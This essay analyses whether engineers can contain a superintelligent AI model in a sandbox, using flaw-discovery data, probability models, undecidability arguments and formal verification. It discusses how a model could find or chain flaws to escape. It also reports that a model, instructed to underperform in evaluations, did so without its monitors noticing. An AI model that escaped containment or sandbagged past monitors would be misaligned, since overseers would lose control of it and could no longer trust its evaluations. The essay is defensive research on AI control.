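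None of these tests compares a model with a funded team that has months to work. The nearest substitute is to test models on software that such teams have already examined for years, and those results are mixed. Mythos Preview found subtle flaws that had survived for many years in heavily tested programs, but it found only the one minor flaw in curl, which is among the most audited programs in the world. Astra's success against a hardened browser and operating system is more impressive. Even so, a flaw that survives for ten years shows only that nobody reported it. Experts may have searched that part of the code and missed the flaw, or never looked there.

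### Faster and cheaper, or beyond human reach

AI systems can find software flaws faster than people, in greater numbers and probably at lower cost, but they haven't been shown to find flaws that no human could.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that, by Mozilla's account, an elite human researcher could have found all 271 of the Firefox flaws it attributes to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's Holley, quoted in Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities*, said the advance was in lowering the cost of finding flaws, because an expert might need months of work for each one. Mozilla also saw no entirely new classes of flaw.

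AI systems can also build exploits cheaply. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model, built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Because the fixes revealed where the flaws were, the test measured the cost of building an exploit, not the ability to discover a flaw.

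To show that a flaw was beyond human reach, researchers would have to give strong experts the same code and plenty of time, and see them fail. The evidence would be stronger if the experts couldn't understand the flaw even after seeing it. As with the strange LIGO design, they could still tell that it was real, in this case from a working exploit. None of the reports from Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks or OpenAI describes such a case.

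For the company's sandbox, though, speed could be enough. Suppose it contains 40 flaws and each takes an expert two months to find. Ten experts would find about five a month and need eight months to find them all. If the test starts after two months, 30 flaws remain, and a model that works a hundred times faster than an expert doesn't need superhuman insight to find one. Vinge calls this kind of advantage, which depends on speed alone, "weak superhumanity".

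Because the engineers can run their own model first, the advantage condition depends more on how the new model compares with their best tool than on how it compares with people.

### The gap between one model and the next

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an unnamed security firm told Anthropic, the model's developer, that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. If the same proportion held for a sandbox in which Mythos 5.2 could find 40 flaws, it would still find six or seven after engineers had used all the other models and fixed everything they found. However, the figure comes from a single Anthropic customer. It may also partly reflect luck, since two runs of the same model can find different flaws, and more runs of the other models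 might have narrowed the gap.

The scores on CVE Rediscovery support the same conclusion. The rise from 78.3% to 89.6% means that Mythos 5.2 found at least 200 published flaws that Mythos 5.1 had missed. Anthropic also reports a rise from 61.7% to 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on that benchmark, but the two laboratories used different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's table has no cybersecurity score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a sister model, Gemini 4 Argon, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index in October, but general ability is only a rough guide to skill at finding flaws.

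Engineers who can use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best of these models, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests are consistent with this, placing GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at exploitation.

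In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a six-month-old tool has about 40% of the capability of a new one. The institute's measure isn't a count of flaws, so this doesn't mean the older tool finds 40% as many.

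A company that trains its own models could also ask the new model to search the sandbox for flaws before the test begins. The engineers would then have a tool as capable as the system they want to contain, which would close the gap if the model reported everything it found, but it might not. According to the GPT-6 Astra System Card, when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model was able to do so without its monitors noticing. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would hide a flaw on its own initiative, but it does mean that engineers can't treat the new model's failure to report any flaws as proof that none remain.

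## Whether software flaws run out

Each flaw that engineers fix helps, even if they can't be sure of finding them all. A sandbox has finitely many lines of code, so it presumably has finitely many flaws, and people and AI tools might find and fix them all if they searched for long enough. The existence condition would then fail for flaws in the code, and the model would be left with only mistaken settings and channels that nobody had considered.

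Security specialists have traditionally been pessimistic about eliminating software flaws, because an attacker needs only one while the defender has to fix them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, written in April 2026 about the Firefox browser, explains that a browser exposes too much code for its makers to have covered all of it with the tools they had, and that an attacker can spend months on any one part. Browser makers therefore never expected to eliminate exploits, and instead tried to make them so expensive that only someone with an almost unlimited budget could afford one. That strategy would probably offer little protection against a superintelligent model.

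The saying doesn't account for layers of defence, though. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the process that displays the page and another to escape the sandbox. The company's model has an easier task because the engineers let it run programs inside their sandbox from the beginning, so it doesn't need the first flaw.

### When more searching helps the defender

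Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. They measure the attacker's success in zero days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the software, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, in units chosen so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Then

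expected zero days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. The "min" is there because nobody can find more than *N* flaws.

If a program has ten flaws and both sides make the same effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days when each side spends one unit of effort. The number rises to a maximum of 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. More effort on both sides therefore favours attack at first and defence later. While both sides search only a little, they mostly look in different places, so the defender misses nearly everything the attacker finds. Once the defender has looked almost everywhere, there are hardly any flaws left that only the attacker could know about.

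The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern survives if returns to effort diminish or if discoveries are correlated, which even helps the defender.

This pattern, and so the optimistic view of software, depends on the defender being able to cover the whole attack surface. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast software with a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. The ship probably can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way, so adding more missiles on both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

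### A sandbox with 100 flaws

An average of 0.9 zero days may sound tolerable for a browser maker, but the ten engineers need to know the chance that the model has any way out at all. Suppose their sandbox has *N* flaws. The model finds each one with probability *a*, and the engineers find and fix each one with probability *d*, all independently. A flaw is usable if the model finds it and the engineers don't, which has probability *a*(1 − *d*). The chance that at least one usable flaw remains is

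1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))<sup>*N*</sup>

For 100 flaws, this gives:

| Model finds (*a*) | Engineers find and fix (*d*) | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |

If both sides go from finding a tenth of the flaws to nine-tenths, the engineers are no safer than before. Their work starts to make them safer only when they have found nearly all the flaws.

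In both of the last two rows, the model is better than the engineers at finding flaws, so the comparative claim is true, but the model's chance of having a way out falls from near certainty to one in ten. To push that chance below 1% against a model that finds everything, the engineers would have to catch 99.99% of the flaws. Alternatively, they could write a much smaller sandbox. With ten flaws instead of 100, catching 99.9% would lower the chance to 1%.

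Layers also help, but not much until nearly all the flaws have been found. Suppose the 100 flaws are split evenly between two layers and the model needs a flaw in each. If the designers and the model each find 99% of the flaws, the model's chance of getting through falls from 63% with one layer to 15% with two. If they each find 90%, its chance with two layers is still 98%.

The least realistic assumption here is that the engineers and the model find flaws independently, since a flaw that is easy for one searcher to find is often easy for another. Suppose each finds 90 of the 100 flaws. The model could then have anywhere from no flaws to use, if both found the same 90, to ten, if it found every flaw the engineers missed. Independent searches would leave it nine on average, which is close to the worst case. The table therefore probably overstates how many flaws the model could use against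 engineers whose AI tools resemble it, provided they can trust those tools.

### Flaws only the attacker can find

Suppose the software also has three flaws that the engineers can't find with any tool they have, however long they look, and the model has an even chance of finding each. Even if the engineers fix all of the original 100, the model still has a usable flaw with probability 1 − (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. In the table, raising the share of flaws fixed from 90% to 99.9% cut the chance of a way out from near certainty to about 10% against a model that finds everything. With the three extra flaws, the same improvement cuts it only to 88.7%.

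The strong form of the argument needs flaws like these, because designers can answer mere speed and numbers by searching longer and starting earlier.

Mozilla rejects the idea that future models will discover flaws beyond human comprehension. It argues that people design software like Firefox in modules so they can reason about whether it is correct, which makes it complex but not arbitrarily complex. It concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

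Even if software has finitely many flaws, people may be unable to find some of them. Mozilla's better evidence is that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, similarly reported in May that AI tools had found new instances of familiar mistakes but no new kinds. But Mozilla rated Mythos Preview only about level with elite researchers, so it would not be expected to find much that they couldn't. These reports are reassuring about 2026, but we can infer little from them about a system far above human level.

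The point about modular design is stronger because it gives a reason to expect invisible flaws to be rare, and designers can act on it. Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI writes a larger share of software, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the complexity of their flaws could grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. The ten engineers could keep their own sandbox simple, but they would have less control over the operating system beneath it.

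### Searching the same code again

Repeated searches of one program, with better tools each time, give some idea of whether its flaws are running out.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025. A later search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and one with Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It fixed 423 security flaws in total in April. Two of the flaws it described were 15 and 20 years old.

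The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system that directed the searches, ran many of them in parallel and discarded claims that a test couldn't reproduce. Using that system with Opus 4.6, Mozilla found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown flaws before it had access to Mythos Preview.

In November, OpenAI said that its newer model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). That is fewer than an older model had found, as one would expect if the old flaws were running out. But OpenAI may also have searched less, or looked at different parts of the code. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. Mozilla also said in May that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's old flaws, partly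 because it was running its tools on selected files.

Counts of published fixes don't settle whether software flaws run out. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that Firefox 159 came with 167 security patches in October. But Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many of the memory errors it found internally into one advisory and now publishes one for each. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Chrome shows no obvious decline either. Arntz (2026), in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*, reports 204 fixes in a single November release.

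Curl is a better example of how to read such numbers. The Mythos Preview scan in May covered 178,000 lines and found only one minor vulnerability. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so little seemed to be left to find.

Many vulnerabilities remained in curl after the May scan, which had shown only how much one scan would find. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026) reported eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier. In April he had guessed that curl might publish close to 50 in the whole year. By November the project had confirmed 81, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

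Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl at once in early November. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. That confirmation rate was below curl's average for the year, though the maintainers had raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg still saw no sign that the reports would stop.

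Stenberg (2026) proposes a test in *Approaching zero bugs?* for whether a project is running out of flaws. If tools can find almost every flaw, the only ones left to find should be those that programmers added recently, so the age of newly found flaws should drop towards zero and the number of bug fixes should fall. As of April, curl's figures showed neither trend. Stenberg admits that one project is weak evidence, but the test would work for any program with good records, including a sandbox.

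### Harmless bugs in combination

The flaws that remain in well-searched code may not all be as minor as the last five in curl. Many of the newer reports involve sequences of options that no real user would choose, and Stenberg would rather treat these as ordinary bugs. This is sensible for a program whose users mean it no harm, but a model trying to get out of a sandbox has no reason to avoid such sequences.

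A superintelligent system may also be able to combine flaws. Axios reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the new models increasingly able to link seemingly minor flaws into a working attack. Thirty-six ordinary bugs make 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations will be useless, but engineers who check each bug separately will never examine them. A strong attacker may be able to exploit a group of bugs that a weak one can't, so the number of flaws in a sandbox depends partly on who is looking. I think flaws that only the attacker can find are more likely to come from such combinations than from a wholly new kind of error.

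But the same arithmetic also helps the engineers. Fixing half of the 36 bugs cuts the number of pairs from 630 to 153. Fixing bugs that seem harmless is therefore more useful against a strong attacker than against a weak one.

### Sparse and dense search

Search is sparse when each side examines a small part of the places where flaws may lie, and dense when it examines nearly all of them. The overlap between two searchers' findings helps show which is the case. Suppose the engineers find 12 flaws, the model finds 40, and six are on both lists. The model has found half of the engineers' flaws, so it has probably found about half of all flaws, which makes the total about 80. If only one flaw were on both lists, the estimate would be 480. Searchers who think alike find the same flaws more often than chance would predict, so this method tends to underestimate the total.

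Older studies of rediscovery suggested that people searching separately rarely find the same flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found a given flaw that a defender finds, so defenders gain little by searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a 2017 RAND study, Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, as the most sophisticated analysis of the question at the time. It supported Rescorla's claim without proving it. Both works describe a period when skilled people did most of the searching. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes, was already automatic, but it covers some code much better than the rest.

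There are signs that reports of flaws overlap more in 2026. Stenberg notes that curl now receives detailed duplicate reports of a kind that people working separately would not have written. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its published totals after finding that many of its reports duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026). There may be fewer flaws left to find, or similar tools may keep looking in the same places, in which case a model that searches differently could still find many more.

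One co-author of Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview thinks AI is moving the search from sparse to dense. Their best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Nobody had searched most of that code before, and severe flaws are often easy to recognise once someone reads the right lines. If the guess is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in the same code. Flaws that depend on precise timing and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols may be exceptions.

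The Firefox results roughly fit this estimate. The Mythos Preview search found 271 flaws, or 77% of the 352 that it and the GPT-6 Cyber search found in total. Its share of all Firefox flaws must be lower if both searches missed some.

Fixing 70 to 80% of flaws is far too little for a sandbox. If a sandbox had 100 flaws and engineers fixed 75, a model with a one-in-five chance of finding each remaining flaw would still have a 99% chance of finding a way out, assuming independence. The estimate supports optimism about the future of software security, but very little confidence in a sandbox that engineers have to use this year.

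### Finding a flaw doesn't fix it

In the calculation, *d* is the probability that the engineers find and fix a flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly assume that a flaw known to both sides is useless to the attacker, which is true only after someone has fixed it.

Repair can lag far behind discovery. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by May 22. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said the count was low because the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had only begun, some maintainers had probably made fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

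Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The company's dashboard includes a ledger of coded fingerprints. Once Anthropic publishes a finding, outsiders can use the ledger to check it against the original record. This answers part of the complaint, but most of the findings are still secret.

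The figures for flaws of every severity show what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The May figures come from Anthropic's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. By November the 90-day period had passed for everything Anthropic had reported in May, so it no longer explains why any of those flaws remain unpatched. If engineers found every flaw in their sandbox and fixed 12% of them, *d* would be 0.12.

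Companies do much better at fixing flaws in code they own. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws in one release, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. Anthropic says that businesses using its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own software. The ten engineers could be just as quick with code they wrote themselves. For a flaw in the operating system, they might have to wait for someone else to patch it or find a way to do without the faulty part.

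何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reports that Mozilla's Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Firefox's head, Ajit Varma, thinks AI is moving fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before attackers use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the flood of newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

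### New flaws and whole classes of flaw

Programmers also keep adding flaws, sometimes in the patches that fix old ones. Curl's developers make about 11 changes to its code a day. If a program gains five flaws a month and each remains for two years, it will contain about 120 at any time. If tools catch each new flaw within a week, it will contain just over one. Mozilla plans to scan changes as programmers submit them, and curl already uses AI to review proposed changes, so the lifetime of new flaws could become very short.

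The engineers can also stop changing their sandbox before the test, which a browser maker can't do for long. But if they freeze the operating system too, they miss any security fixes released in the meantime.

Designers can also block a whole type of flaw at once. After researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times through the same type of weakness, Mozilla changed the browser's design to block that type by default. When it later examined the records of its AI searches, it saw many attempts to use the same route, all of which failed. A change like this can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, including some that only a stronger searcher would have noticed.

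How much it helps to prevent a class of flaws depends on how many flaws belong to it. People often urge Stenberg to rewrite curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. By his count, this would probably have avoided 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl in 2026.

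## What mathematical proof can rule out

Even after repeated searches, curl's maintainers didn't know how many flaws were left. A mathematical proof could settle that question for a sandbox, because it covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought to try. But people have also used mathematics to argue that no method could contain a superintelligent system.

### The argument that containment is impossible

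In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues treat containment as a test that a program must pass before it runs. Given a program *R* and an input *D*, which may be as complex as the state of the world, a procedure called Harm(*R*, *D*) decides whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. A control procedure blocks the run if it would and allows it otherwise. They call this the harming problem and prove that no procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

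Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues show that anyone who could solve the harming problem could solve this one too:

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and suppose we want to know whether *T* stops.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
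3. Since *T* can't hurt anyone by itself, the new program harms people if and only if *T* stops.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. "Yes" means that *T* stops, and "no" means that it runs forever.

No procedure can give the right answer in step 4 every time, so Harm can't exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. By similar reasoning, there is no general test for whether a program will ever open a forbidden folder.

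Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligent system can run any program and take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm could contain such a system in all circumstances.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only a test that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. The ten engineers don't need their sandbox to allow every harmless run, because refusing some harmless requests makes the model less useful but doesn't let it escape.

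Suppose the engineers want to stop programs from writing outside one folder. They use a simple language in which the write instruction is the only way to change a file. Their check reads each program before it runs, and accepts it only if every write instruction gives the full name of a file in the allowed folder.

| Program | Would it ever write outside the folder? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Write "done" to a named file in the folder | No | Accept |
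| Write "done" to a named file outside the folder | Yes | Refuse |
| Make up a file name from today's date, then write to that file in the folder | No | Refuse |
| Search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and write outside the folder after finding one | No | Refuse |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. In 1990, nobody knew whether the last program was harmless, because the theorem was still unproved after about 350 years of attempts. Andrew Wiles has since proved it, so we now know that the program is harmless because its search would never end. The check gives the same answer in either year, because it looks only at the write instruction. It never accepts a harmful program, but it rejects two harmless ones.

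The engineers can also avoid prediction altogether by using a permission check, which examines each write request when the program makes it and refuses any outside the folder. The Fermat program could then run for as long as anyone liked. If the engineers set a time limit of an hour, they can easily find out whether a program stops within it by running the program for an hour and then switching it off.

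Alfonseca and colleagues discuss proofs about restricted kinds of program, but argue that this approach "cannot be useful" for superintelligence, because such a system is general-purpose and takes the whole world as its input. That is a good reason not to expect a proof about the model, but it doesn't apply to the sandbox, which is a separate program that the engineers can make as simple as they like.

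Part of the argument still holds despite this reply, because controlling file requests can't rule out all harm. A sandbox that blocks all unauthorized access to the folder still passes on the model's answers, and no permission check can determine what an engineer will do after reading them.

Undecidability also limits the model. No general procedure can find every flaw in every program, so even a superintelligent system has no method guaranteed to find a bypass. It might still find one in a particular sandbox, and the engineers might be able to prove that a particular sandbox has none.

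In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control is unattainable because of incomputability and four other limits, including incompleteness and unverifiability. Haider defines complete control to include the ability to predict everything the AI does, which sandboxing doesn't require.

### Specification, proof and checker

Formal verification means proving that a program's code meets a specification, which defines in exact logical terms what the program must do. Another program, the checker, goes through the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, so the engineers don't have to trust the proof's author.

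The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls memory and what each program may do. The main proof shows that seL4's C code always behaves as its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C, of which the original proof covered 7,500. The proof took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every line of verified code. Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including much new research.

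In a talk about the project, NICTA (2009), the Australian organisation where the team worked, reported that the first version in C took two weeks to write, while verifying the kernel took 12 person-years. At that rate, verifying curl's 178,000 lines would take about 285 person-years.

The same talk compared the bugs the team found by testing and by verification. Testing found 16, only 3% of the known total. Verification found about 460 more: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Nearly a third of the errors were in the specification, which means that even experts make many mistakes when they write down what they want a program to do.

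CompCert is a verified compiler: it translates C code into processor instructions, with a proof that the translated program behaves like the original. A faulty compiler can put a flaw into a program whose source code is perfect. The seL4 project quotes a 2011 study in which researchers tested many compilers on randomly generated programs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and the version then under development was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslations. CompCert's earlier errors had been in an unverified part that reads the source code, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

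These results show that verification works where people apply it. If code is covered by a correct proof, it contains no bypass that the specification forbids, so a model could not find one even if it were far better at searching than the engineers.

### Where the guarantee stops

A valid proof is no help if the specification leaves out something important. The AI-built compression library lean-zip has a theorem that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Taken alone, this theorem would also be true of a program that copied the data without compressing it. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that lean-zip didn't create, which are what an attacker would send. (Its developers proved other properties as well.)

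The ten engineers could make a similar mistake. They might prove that only the logging program can write to the log, but that would still be true if the model filled the disk so that nothing more could be logged.

Every proof also has a trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct. For seL4, this includes the code that starts the kernel, some handwritten low-level code, the management of the processor's caches, and hardware that "works as advertised", according to the project's *What the Proofs Assume*. More work can shrink the trusted base. The seL4 proofs used to assume that the compiler was correct, but the project now has an automatic tool that proves the compiled kernel matches its source code, at least with moderate optimisation. Describing a different machine-checked result, the Ethereum Foundation also includes the tools that translate a program into the proof language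 and the wording of the theorems.

Some effects are outside the proof's model. The correctness proof for seL4 doesn't cover time, for example, and information can leak through timing beneath a verified kernel.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the places where such gaps cause trouble in practice. They spent more than eight months examining three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs:

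| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied a repeated message twice and overwrote newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | Changing seven lines disabled an important feature, and the program still passed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

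Finding no bugs in the protocols is impressive, because they are notoriously hard to get right. But the connecting code in one system with a machine-checked proof had a serious security flaw that let a user make a server carry out extra commands hidden inside a single request.

Most of these bugs were in the components that connect the verified code to everything else. These components were only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can test them very thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. However, all three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed problems deeper in the trusted base, such as in the operating system.

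### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want to make proof a condition for running any powerful software. They build on "proof-carrying code", proposed by George Necula in the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would put this check into secure hardware and also apply it to machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers.

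Proponents of mathematical proof argue that however superintelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a false proof should fail the check. The AI would not be allowed to write the checker, which can be very small. One existing checker is about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing less than proof is good enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is reasonable in principle, since checking every state would prove any property that holds. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states, which is too many to check. Failing to find a proof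 doesn't show that none exists, so a sandbox could be perfectly secure even though nobody can prove it.

Critics object that proofs are about symbols, while the worst dangers of AI are in the physical world. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, somebody would have to define harm and predict the effect of any sequence on a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The buyer would still have to check that the machine matched the one in the proof. AI might eventually help build the necessary models of biology, but an AI capable of this might already be as dangerous as the systems the proofs were meant to control.

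Supporters reply that engineers can design new systems with proof in mind, so nobody has to verify arbitrary existing ones. Many useful specifications are simple and reusable, such as the rule that a program never reads memory outside its own area. Their first priority is to secure software, cryptography and hardware against AI, which requires much less than proving that the AI itself will behave well. The two sides disagree less about this than about biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

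A sandbox is one of the easier cases because files, folders and requests are already symbols, and the engineers decide the rules. They still have to choose those rules carefully. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that admits a thief with a stolen password meets that specification.

Proof also becomes much harder when the model can contact other systems. Suppose it is allowed to query another company's database. The engineers can prove that their sandbox passes on only properly formed queries, but some series of these queries might still trigger an unknown flaw in the database. To rule this out, the engineers would also need a proof about the other company's software.

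### Verifying the container

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied proof to an agent framework, the software that carries out an AI model's requests. To open a file, for example, the model outputs a request, and the framework either opens the file or refuses. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool.

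The proof assumes nothing about the model's intelligence or goals, and allows it to output any action from a set *A*, in any order. The proof first shows that every step in a simplified version of the framework obeys the safety policy, whichever action in *A* the model chooses. It then shows that every step of the detailed version matches a permitted step of the simplified one. It follows by induction that no sequence of actions, however long or clever, can make the detailed version break the policy.

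The policy for PocketFlow allows the model to read files only in its workspace, use only the tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the proof's assumptions hold, a superintelligent model has no better chance of getting the framework to break these rules than a program that picks its requests at random.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the model can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this "effect exclusivity". If the model could reach the network through a flaw in the operating system, the theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't cover the escape. They therefore recommend putting an ordinary sandbox underneath the framework. The sandbox can fail too, and they cite a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade.

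The interface must also be narrow. PocketFlow has four kinds of action, each easy to describe. If one of them were "run any command", the guarantee would be only as strong as the limits on those commands. The ten engineers need something close to that action, because their test requires the model to write and run programs. They could prove that the framework starts programs only in the right folder, but what a program could do after that would depend on the operating system.

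Moon and Varshney's experiments, in which AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, also produced a specification that was true but protected nothing. Normally, the model that wrote the safety property couldn't see the framework's code, so it couldn't just describe what the code already did. For comparison, they ran the process again with the code visible. In one case the standard template had no suitable place for a sensitive action, and the model left the nearest field blank. The safety rule then applied to an empty list, so it was automatically true, and the specification passed all three of their quality checks and the final proof.

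### How far AI has cut the cost

Each of Moon and Varshney's four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Even the longest used only about a thirtieth of the tokens the AI Security Institute allowed for one attack on its practice network. The runs took far less work than the 25 person-years spent on seL4, though PocketFlow is a far simpler program.

The work on lean-zip was more substantial. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the developer Kim Morrison and Anthropic's Claude Code built the library in about two months, over roughly 660 sessions. They used Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker.

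*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another Claude agent's attack on lean-zip. The blog's author first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it learned that the code was verified. In more than 105 million automatic tests, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a malicious file could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that all Lean programs rely on. As in the older systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the problems were in surrounding code that the proof didn't cover.

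Companies have started to verify parts of widely used software:

- Runtime Verification (2026) proved that one component of Android's Binder driver, which processes untrusted data on three billion devices, never triggers an emergency stop, whatever data a program sends it.
- For another project, Runtime Verification picked a Linux component that handles video devices, because the same class of flaw had appeared in it twice, sixteen years apart. The plan was to rewrite it in a safer language and then prove that the class was gone.
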